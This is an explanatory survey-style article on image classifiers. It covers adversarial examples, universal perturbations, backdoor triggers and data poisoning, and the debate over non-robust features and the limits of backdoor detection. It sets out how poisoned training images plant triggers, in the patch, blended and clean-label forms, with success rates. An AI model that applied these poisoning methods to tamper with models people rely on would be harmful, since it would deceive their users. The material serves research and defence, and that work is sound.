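# Backdoor Triggers, Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Non-Robust Features

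## Adversarial examples, universal perturbations and backdoor triggers

Backdoor triggers and universal adversarial perturbations both let an attacker control an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. The attacker makes the same change to any picture, such as adding faint noise or a small sticker in a corner, and the classifier almost always puts the picture in the class the attacker chose. A universal perturbation works on a model trained normally on clean data, while a trigger usually works because someone tampered with the training.

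An image x is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel if the image is in colour. The classifier f turns x into one score per class, and the predicted class C(x) is the one with the highest score. The scores depend on parameters θ, often millions of them. Training starts from a set of images x with labels y and adjusts θ to lower the average loss L(f(x), y), which is small when the model gives label y a high probability. Under the usual loss, cross-entropy, a probability of 0.9 for the right label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training doesn't check why a prediction is right, so the model can learn any regularity that lowers the average loss, whether or not a person would notice it in the images.

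### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a target class t, they looked for the smallest change δ that makes the classifier label x + δ as t, and they found a barely visible one for every image they tried on every network they studied. Random noise is far less effective. In their tests on handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% with noise that made the digits hardly readable, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than its size. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) call such changes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

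"Small" needs a measure, which mathematicians call a norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Take a grey image of only four pixels and the change δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0):

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that change. Here it is 2.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
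- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, here 0.4.

The three norms can rank the same two alterations in opposite orders. In a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, shifting every colour value by 8/255 gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.03, an L2 norm of about 1.7 and an L0 norm of 1,024. Turning a black 3-by-3 corner white gives an L-infinity norm of 1, an L2 norm of about 5.2 and an L0 norm of 9. The colour shift is therefore smaller by L-infinity and L2 but larger by L0. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm matches human perception perfectly.

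An attack or defence fixes a norm and a perturbation budget ε, and allows only changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Some papers measure pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so a budget of 10 on the first scale is about 0.04 on the second. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular class t, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

### One perturbation for every image

An attacker must compute an ordinary adversarial perturbation separately for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single δ within the budget such that C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) for most natural images x. An attacker who has such a δ only needs to add it to each new image. The researchers computed one for each of six networks using 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and tested it on 50,000 others. With an L-infinity budget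 of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, the perturbations changed the predicted class for 78% to 94% of the new images, depending on the network.

The targeted version sends all images to the same class. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, write it as an optimisation problem:

min over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of E[ L(f(x + δ), t) ]

E is the average over images from the data distribution. The formula describes the one allowed change δ that makes the model most confident in class t, on average over all images. With a single x instead of the average, it describes an ordinary targeted adversarial example, so the only technical difference is that δ is shared across images. Park and colleagues note that no threshold separates "universal" perturbations from others. The share of images on which a perturbation must work depends on the purpose.

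The standard way to solve either problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to reduce the loss. PGD takes a short step in that direction and, if δ is now outside the budget, moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Under L-infinity, this means clipping each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. PGD repeats these two operations until the loss stops falling. For a universal perturbation, it averages the gradient over a batch of images, so that δ moves towards changes that reduce the loss on many of them at once. The fast gradient sign method, an older shortcut, takes a single step of size ε.

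PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, since a neural network's loss has many of them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, which is why later work so often uses PGD as a benchmark.

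### Adversarial training

The same paper gave the usual form of the main defence, adversarial training:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner problem, the attack, is to find for each training image the allowed change that most increases the loss on the label y. The outer problem, training, is to choose parameters that keep the loss low under those changes. In practice, PGD perturbs each image in a batch to raise the loss, an ordinary training step updates the model on the perturbed images with their original labels, and the process repeats.

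The inner maximum in the formula allows a different δ for each image. A universal perturbation is the special case in which δ is the same for every image, so a model with no adversarial examples inside a budget has no universal perturbation inside it either. This protection covers only perturbations in the allowed set. A bright 3-by-3 patch on a dark corner lies far outside an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so the formula does not guarantee protection against it. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares several choices of allowed set, including one that moves pixels around instead of changing their values.

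### Backdoor attacks

Backdoor attacks on neural networks date from 2017. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. A dishonest trainer needs the network to reach normal accuracy on clean images, because the user will test it on some and reject it if it fails. The network must also give the attacker's answer on images that carry the trigger. In a targeted attack, that answer is the class t.

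The simplest trigger is a patch:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here p is an image that holds the trigger pattern, m is a mask that equals 1 at the pixels the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ denotes pixelwise multiplication. The formula replaces the covered pixels with the pattern and leaves the rest of the original image unchanged. Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, added the pattern to the copies, gave them the labels they wanted the network to produce, and trained on the enlarged set.

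A single bright pixel in the corner of an image was enough to trigger a backdoor in a handwritten-digit classifier. Across all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, at most 0.09% of the triggered images failed to get the intended label, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. With American traffic signs, a yellow square the size of a sticky note caused about 90% of stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs. In a variant of the sign experiment where the wrong label was random, the square lowered the poisoned network's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%, while the same square lowered the accuracy of a network trained on clean data from 90.0% to 82.0%. The square therefore does some harm by itself, but most of its effect came from the poisoned training.

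Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied a weaker attacker, who can slip a few examples into the training data but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. One of their triggers covers the whole picture faintly:

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · p

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. At α = 0.2, a dark pixel with value 0.1 under a white pattern pixel becomes 0.28. With a cartoon or random noise as the pattern, 115 poisoned images in a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 were enough to make the backdoor work more than 80% of the time.

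A universal perturbation adds the same vector to every image, but neither formula does. A white patch, for example, changes a black corner a lot and leaves a white corner unchanged. Some triggers come closer. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) used a faint version of the corner patch that adds a fixed amount to some pixels and subtracts it from others. At the lowest setting, the amount was 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Apart from clipping at black and white, that trigger is a fixed vector within an L-infinity budget of 16/255, which is the form of a universal perturbation.

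### Dirty labels, clean labels and the success rate

Gu and colleagues changed the labels of the images they poisoned. This is called dirty-label poisoning, and a person inspecting the data can notice it, because a picture of a dog with a small square in the corner is clearly mislabeled as "bird". Turner and colleagues showed that a simple filter can find some of these images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

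In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters images but every label stays correct. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the American standards agency, treats this as the more realistic case because attackers often control what goes into a dataset but not who labels it. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) rates it as far harder to detect.

Poisoning only correctly labelled images is also harder. When Turner and colleagues put the patch only on images that already belonged to the target class, the attack mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the class poisoned, the trigger worked more than half the time for just one of the ten classes. A model can recognise a bird with a patch by its wings and beak, so the patch adds nothing to the prediction and the model is unlikely to learn it. The attack became effective when they made the poisoned images hard to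 classify, for instance by applying an adversarial perturbation before adding the patch. Then 75 poisoned images were enough to pass 50% success on half of the classes. The training loss on those images stayed low with the patch and high without it, which is good evidence that the model was relying on the patch. Models seem to learn a trigger when it helps predict the label and the rest of the image does not.

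The standard measure of all these attacks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of altered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Papers differ in a detail. Turner and colleagues leave out test images whose true class is already t:

ASR = P[ C(x′) = t, given y ≠ t ]

When Park and colleagues measure the attack success rate (ASR) of universal perturbations, they count every image, including those already in the target class. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model that ignores the perturbation scores 10% on this measure, but 0% if those images are excluded. The difference is trivial when an attack succeeds 95% of the time, but it can mislead when a defence has brought the rate down to near chance. For a backdoor, the ASR also means little without the accuracy on clean images, because a model that answers "bird" to everything has a perfect ASR for birds.

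### The same effect from different causes

At test time, a targeted universal perturbation and a backdoor trigger are hard to tell apart. In both cases, the attacker applies one pattern, prepared in advance, to any image and gets class t. But as NIST notes, a backdoor attack requires control over both the training data and the test inputs, while a universal perturbation requires control over only the test inputs.

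Gu and colleagues considered backdoors and adversarial examples different in kind because they arise differently. They wrote that adversarial inputs "can be thought of as bugs in non-malicious models", whereas their own attack adds a backdoor to the model. They expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, since networks are meant to detect properties of inputs and treat inputs with those properties differently.

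Later work has made that distinction less clear. On one influential account, adversarial perturbations exploit non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small change can reverse. If so, the perturbations are not merely a malfunction. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor trigger is also just another feature of the training data. They point out that adding a tennis ball to a picture can push an ImageNet classifier towards the class "tennis ball", even though nobody has poisoned the data. However, two attacks can produce the same output through different computations in a network, and researchers have proposed formal tests intended to distinguish planted triggers from universal perturbations. The question is whether these two attacks, which look alike at test time but have different causes,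 exploit the same thing in the model.

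## The evidence that adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns in the data

Early explanations of adversarial examples treated them as a defect of the classifier. Researchers blamed overfitting to a limited set of training images, or the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, where many points lie close to any decision boundary. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the cause lies at least partly in the data. They argued that adversarial perturbations work by reversing non-robust features, which a model learns because they predict the label.

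### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its average square is 1. Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make.

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ. Its value tends to have the same sign as the label.
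- A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ. It still agrees with the label on average after the worst allowed change to each image.
- A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels in colour, so it has 3,072 values, and each value has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In class +1, a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses shifts every value by 0.01, which is too little to see. In class −1, the signs are reversed. If a model multiplies each value by the pattern's sign and averages all 3,072, the noise shrinks to about 0.002, and the average is close to +0.01 or −0.01. Its sign therefore identifies the class almost without error, and dividing the average by 0.01 gives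 a feature with a usefulness of about 1. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or 0.031, can move the average from +0.01 to −0.021, which lowers the feature's worst-case usefulness to about −2.1. If one class were instead 0.3 brighter than grey and the other 0.3 darker, the same budget would lower the usefulness of brightness only from 1 to 0.9.

In this framework, a classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Standard training rewards a feature only for its correlation with the label, so it treats the faint pattern and the brightness alike. Adversarial training penalises reliance on the faint pattern, because the worst allowed change reverses it. Which features count as robust depends on Δ, which people choose to match what they consider a negligible change. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon".

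They worked out the effect of adversarial training mathematically for two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds of points with opposite means and the same variances. The best standard classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance σ². A coordinate that hardly varies within a class therefore gets a large weight even if the two class means are close together. Adversarial training with a small L2 budget learns the same means but replaces each variance by

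σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. With 1/λ = 0.01, a variance of 1 rises by 2%, while a variance of 0.0001 becomes 110 times as large. The weight on the second coordinate shrinks by the same factor, although that coordinate was a good predictor.

### Rebuilding the training set from a robust model's features

If the framework is right, standard training on a dataset without useful non-robust features should produce a robust model. Nobody can list the features of real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network to filter them. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. Its second-to-last layer turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x). The final scores are weighted sums of those numbers, so g(x) holds the features the model uses.

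For each training image x with label y, the researchers picked another training image at random, altered it by gradient descent until its representation was as close as possible to g(x), and labeled the result y. Patterns that the robust model ignores should stay roughly as they were in the randomly chosen image, where they carry no information about y. For comparison, the researchers built a second dataset the same way with a standard model. Each image in it looks like the random starting image, not x.

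They then trained new networks on each dataset in the standard way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, data rebuilt from the robust model | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
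| Standard, data rebuilt from the standard model | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The first and third rows use the same training method, yet accuracy under the smaller attack rises from 4.5% to 48.2%. Standard training therefore does not produce a fragile model on every dataset. Much longer attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered the accuracy by no more than two points, so the robustness is not an artefact of a weak test. The model is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one, and later work disputes the reason for the gap.

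### Training on images that look mislabelled

The more surprising experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every training image until a standard classifier assigned it to a target class t, then labeled it t. The L2 budget was again 0.5, or about 2 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. To a person, a perturbed picture of a cat still looks unaltered, but its label is wrong. The researchers trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with their true labels.

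They chose the target in two ways. In the random-target set, t is any class with equal probability. In the shifted-target set, t is always the next class in the list, so every cat is labeled "deer". New networks trained on the random-target set classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and those trained on the shifted-target set classified 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

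The perturbations must contain information about what real members of the target class look like, because the second network did much better than chance on normal test images. Suppose the first network had put a large weight on some property that has nothing to do with cats or deer in real photographs. The perturbations would change that property, and the second network would learn to rely on it. It would then do no better than chance on normal test images. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial perturbations only exploit accidents of one classifier.

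The shifted-target set is the stricter test because the visible content of each image points to the wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would call cats "deer" and fail on the normal test set. Instead, the network's predictions matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues generated the perturbations with an adversarially trained model, the predictions matched the true labels 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time. Small perturbations barely change a robust model's predictions, so those images contained few non-robust cues for the new label, and the network trained on them learned the shapes.

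The journal *Distill* invited comments on the paper, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commentators, both initially sceptical, independently reproduced the relabelling result. The effect is much weaker with universal perturbations. Park and colleagues reached 23.2% with these, compared with 74.5% for image-specific ones.

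### Shared features and transfer between models

An adversarial example computed for one network often fools another with a different architecture and different training data. This is much easier to explain if the networks learned the same non-robust features from similar data than if perturbations exploited the quirks of a single network. A perturbation that reverses a shared feature affects every model that uses it.

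Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on a shifted-target set made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on normal test images, which indicates how readily that architecture learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They also measured how often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 fooled a standard model of each architecture. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were fooled more often by the transferred examples. The account predicts this trend, though with only five points the trend is rough.

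### Leakage, distillation and a loose definition

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) points out another way a network could learn from the random-target set. For example, a robust feature might equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling makes it uncorrelated with the new labels. But if the attack nudges each value by 0.1 towards its new label, the feature becomes weakly correlated with that label, and a network can learn from this robust feature.

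To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust linear features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on normal test images after training on the random-target set, but only 6.8%, below chance, after training on the shifted-target set. Leakage could therefore explain a good part of the 63.3%, and more complex robust features might leak more. It does not explain the 43.7%, because the robust features in the shifted-target set still indicate the original class. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of that accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this concern was one of their main reasons for building the shifted-target set.

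Another commentator, Eric Wallace, showed that a network can also learn from a different model's training errors, or from that model's predictions on images from an unrelated dataset. Training on the relabelled images may therefore just copy the first model, a process known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment works across architectures, so the second network cannot be copying the first one's weights. It can copy the first network's choice of features, but that would not help it classify real images unless those features were predictive.

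The relabelling experiment supports the claim that adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns better than the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature does. Goh, in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), constructed contaminated features by adding a useless, fragile component to a useful, robust one. The sum meets the definition, although everything predictive in it is robust. Nakkiran, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), called the definition vacuous because one can construct such a feature for any data distribution. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the definition allows contaminated features but argued that the shifted-target result rules them out as the explanation. If the features were contaminated, the attack would reverse only the useless component, and the second network would learn to associate the robust component with the wrong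 class.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran also built adversarial examples that are bugs in the original sense. The method perturbs an image so that one network f predicts the target t while ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀, trained separately on the same data, keep predicting the true class y. It minimises

L(f(x + δ), t) + average over i of L(f_i(x + δ), y)

The first term alone is the usual targeted attack. The second discourages changes that would also mislead the other networks, such as changes to a feature they all share.

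With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled f 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as ordinary PGD at 99.6%. They made a freshly trained network predict the same target class only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-target experiment with them, the new network classified 2.5% of normal test images correctly and matched the shifted labels on 75.9%, because it had learned only the visible shapes. A network can therefore have adversarial examples that carry no useful information about the target class.

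In a second demonstration, Nakkiran removed non-robust features from the data. Each image was all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier for this task can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, including those with wrong labels, pixel changes of 0.01 were enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

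Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They meant that fixing every bug would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, as one would expect if shared features cause transfer.

However, Nakkiran's figures for ordinary PGD limit another argument by Engstrom and colleagues, that networks trained on the shifted-target set follow the non-robust features more than the robust ones. Nakkiran's replication found this with L2 perturbations (33.2% on the true labels, 27.3% on the shifted ones), but the order reversed with L-infinity perturbations (23.7% and 40.4%). Networks can learn non-robust features even when robust ones indicate a different label, but which kind dominates depends on the attack.

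### How often ordinary attacks find bugs

Nakkiran had to search for bugs deliberately, whereas Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often a normal attack finds them. They define an adversarial bug as an adversarial example that does not depend on adding or removing predictive features of the data. To identify bugs, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged the copies' predictions. They then measured how far this average moves between the original and the perturbed image, divided by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the perturbation affects only the attacked network, which suggests a bug, while a score of 1 means that the average moves as far as if the image had really changed class.

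The result depends strongly on the budget. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the share of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.1 was 64.3% at an L-infinity budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Attacks with very small budgets thus find mostly bugs, while nearly all attacks at the usual budget of 8/255 change features that the copies share. The measure counts anything several networks have in common as a feature of the data, so it would wrongly include a quirk shared by every network of one design. Two checks make this less worrying. Training on bugs of Nakkiran's kind gave only 7.8% to 11.3% accuracy on normal images, against 33.4% to 62.0% for ordinary perturbations. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, only 3.9% of the bugs kept their target class, against 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples.

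The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low under small changes to its weights, reduced the share of low-scoring examples at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It left the average L2 change needed to alter the shared features at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised that average to 1.61.

### Useful for which task?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are by testing them outside supervised learning, in methods that train a network without labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair; in masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden parts of an image; and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. Non-robust features were of little use in any of these methods,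 while robust features and ordinary image features carried over well. Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training.

This finding narrows the 2019 claim without contradicting it. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and a pattern can separate cats from deer without helping a network reconstruct a picture. But the finding counts against the idea that non-robust features are as much a part of the image's content as ears and tails, and differ only in that people can't see them.

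Li and colleagues also found that networks trained without labels on robust features are still largely vulnerable to a strong set of attacks. They took this as a sign that robust features alone may not be enough for robustness. Crawford and colleagues instead conclude that the "robust" dataset still contained non-robust features, which the network learned again through standard training. In their replication with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, but a network trained normally on the "robust" dataset rebuilt from it kept only 2.0%. If bugs caused the gap, most successful attacks on the second network would score near zero on their measure, but only 9.6% scored below 0.1. When they rebuilt the dataset again from the second network's features, the images looked like those from a standard model. If Crawford and colleagues are right, the first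 experiment of Ilyas and colleagues reduced the non-robust features in the data but did not remove them.

### Medical images and unmodified photographs

Most of this evidence comes from small photographs of animals and vehicles. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five medical datasets, including tissue slides, X-rays and ultrasound. A network trained only on relabelled images reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on detecting pneumonia, where chance is 50%. They did not use shifted targets, so leakage of robust features may account for some of that accuracy.

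Their comparison with adversarial training does not have that problem. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%, which suggests that the features it suppresses were helping. It raised accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on images degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar faults. So non-robust features seem to help on images like those in the training set but hurt when image quality changes, even without an attacker.

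Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, argue that these features can also mislead a model on clean images. Of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, a standard ResNet-50 got 2,140 (4.3%) wrong that an adversarially trained one got right. The reverse happened for 5,002 images (10.0%). When a filter removed fine detail from the 2,140 images, the standard model classified 31.8% of them correctly. On images that only the standard model had classified correctly, a stronger filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. The same kind of detail apparently helps the model on some images and misleads it on others.

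The size of the effect is uncertain. Any two networks disagree on some images, and because the standard model starts at 0% on the selected ones, changing its answers can raise its score but not lower it. The selection is also unstable. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the group and added 873 others.

Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the fine detail of a misclassified image onto a correctly classified one. The model then assigned the second image the first one's wrong class in only 0.17% of cases. Unlike a universal perturbation, this naturally occurring detail misleads the model only in combination with the image it came from.

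### Superposition

The 2019 account describes patterns in data but does not explain how a network represents them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) traces adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. For instance, a two-dimensional layer can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Because these directions are not perpendicular, activating one feature also changes the readings of the other two, and an attacker can exploit this interference. Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial training reduces superposition.

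*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this to non-robust features using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. In one test, 30 features with high values stood for robust features, and 70 with values thirty times smaller stood for non-robust ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings, while standard networks kept all 100 at two of them. With fewer features left to represent, superposition fell.

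The design makes this outcome likely. The attack budget is about 1 or slightly more, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can always wipe it out. The networks also reconstruct their input rather than classify it. Still, the experiment shows how the two accounts could fit together, with the data supplying the fragile features and superposition determining how they interfere. Interference specific to one network could not alone explain the shifted-target result, because a second network would learn nothing about real images from it. The interference would have to follow from the data closely enough to recur across networks.

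### What is left of the claim

The central claim of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) has held up. Image datasets contain patterns that predict the label and that small perturbations can reverse, and ordinary attacks at ordinary perturbation sizes mostly exploit these patterns. "Not bugs" is too strong, because some adversarial examples are bugs, and these dominate when perturbations are very small. The patterns are also useful only for predicting labels, and no one has cleanly separated them from robust features in real images.

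Nakkiran noted that the claim has a consequence for data poisoning. In the shifted-target set, each cat image is perturbed towards "deer" and labelled "deer", and a network trained on the set recognises real deer. If an attacker perturbs the images in the same way but keeps the label "cat", the network should by the same logic learn to associate the patterns of deer with "cat". If the original CIFAR-10 result carried over, it would put 43.7% of clean test images into the class listed just before their own, even though every training image looks normal and is correctly labelled. Unlike a backdoor attack, which adds a new pattern as a trigger, this attack misuses patterns already in the data.

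## Backdoor triggers as features added to the training data

An attacker can make a meaningless pattern, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, predict a label by adding it to the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that once the pattern is there, nobody can distinguish it from the features that already predicted a label without making some assumption about the data.

### Hats and tennis balls

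Many defences against backdoors look for outliers in the training set. They borrow from robust statistics, where a share 1 − ε of the data comes from a known distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. The task is to find the adversary's points or to learn well despite them. Methods for this problem rely on strong assumptions about the clean data, for instance that it is roughly Gaussian. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so "outlier" has no precise meaning in a set of photographs.

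In the first of two examples of the problem, Khaddaj and colleagues generated images of hats and pasted them onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, leaving the labels unchanged. A model trained on this set became very sensitive to hats, and they report that it most often answered "cat" when a hat was added to a picture from another class. Judged by its effect, this is a clean-label backdoor attack. But the training set still contains only fairly plausible pictures with correct labels, and a detector that flagged the hat pictures would need a criterion for treating hats differently from fur or whiskers.

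The second example, the tennis ball, involves no poisoning. Most pictures in the class contain a small yellow ball, and a plain yellow circle reliably triggered the class when placed on pictures from other classes. Khaddaj and colleagues cite a similar finding for CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to a picture makes a model more likely to answer "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most types of planted trigger, and Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, find patterns in unpoisoned ImageNet that steer models of several architectures.

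*Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which deals with natural backdoors in models of program code, locates the risk in a model's abnormal reliance on a feature, and does not count a feature as a natural backdoor merely because it is highly predictive. By that standard, a yellow ball is a legitimate cue for recognizing a tennis-ball picture, and the fault is that a yellow circle outweighs an entire dog. The paper concedes that the boundary is not always clear in practice.

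### Every defence assumes something

If triggers and features look alike, a defence can work only by assuming something about one or the other. Khaddaj and colleagues went through the main families of defences and found an assumption in each, together with a way for it to fail:

- Some defences expect poisoned and clean images to form separate groups in the network's internal representation. An attacker who knows this can design poison that does not separate.
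- Others expect a particular kind of trigger, for instance one with a small L2 norm. A hat is not small.
- Others expect that training on poisoned images does not improve accuracy on clean ones. Clean-label poison can violate this.
- Certified defences, which guarantee that no attack below a certain size can succeed, expect the patterns needed for good accuracy to occur in more images than the attacker can alter. Many useful patterns are rare, so in practice the guarantee covers only very small attacks.

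Consistent with the second point, *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) reports that backdoors triggered by physical objects resist all the defences designed for digital patterns.

These examples make the claim plausible but don't prove it. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) supplies a theorem. A detector receives a trained model and some clean samples, and must decide whether the training data was poisoned. Both answers are equally likely in advance, so guessing gives an error rate of 1/2. The paper then makes the task easier by giving the detector the whole training set and the exact clean distribution, withholding only the distribution of the attacker's examples.

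The theorem covers all pairs of clean and poisoned distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance is 1 when the two do not overlap, so β is the largest overlap allowed. To keep its error rate at or below α on every such pair, a detector needs at least

N ≥ ½ log 2α + √( ¼ (log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) · log(1/(2α)) )

training examples, where |X| is the number of different examples that could exist. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so |X| is at least 256 to the power 3,072. With an overlap of 0.1 and an error rate of 5%, N is then a number with about 3,700 digits. If |X| is infinite, no detector beats a coin toss on every pair.

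This is a worst-case result. For each detector, some combination of clean data and attack defeats it, but Pichler and colleagues point out that the same detector may do well against the attacks people actually use. The bound also vanishes at β = 0, when poisoned examples could never occur in clean data. The claim that triggers are indistinguishable from features is therefore much stronger for a hat on a cat, which can occur in clean data, than for a red square of one exact colour in one exact place, which practically never does. However, a real defender has only samples of the clean distribution.

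### Measuring the strength of a feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues chose one about the trigger's effect on the model, whatever the trigger looks like. They assume that it is the strongest feature in the training set. For them, a feature is a yes-or-no function φ that equals 1 if an image has a property, such as cat ears or a red square, and 0 if it does not. (Ilyas and colleagues allow any number as the value.) Three definitions lead from there to strength:

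- The support Φ(S) of a feature in a training set S is the set of examples in S with φ(x) = 1. The support of a trigger includes all the poisoned images.
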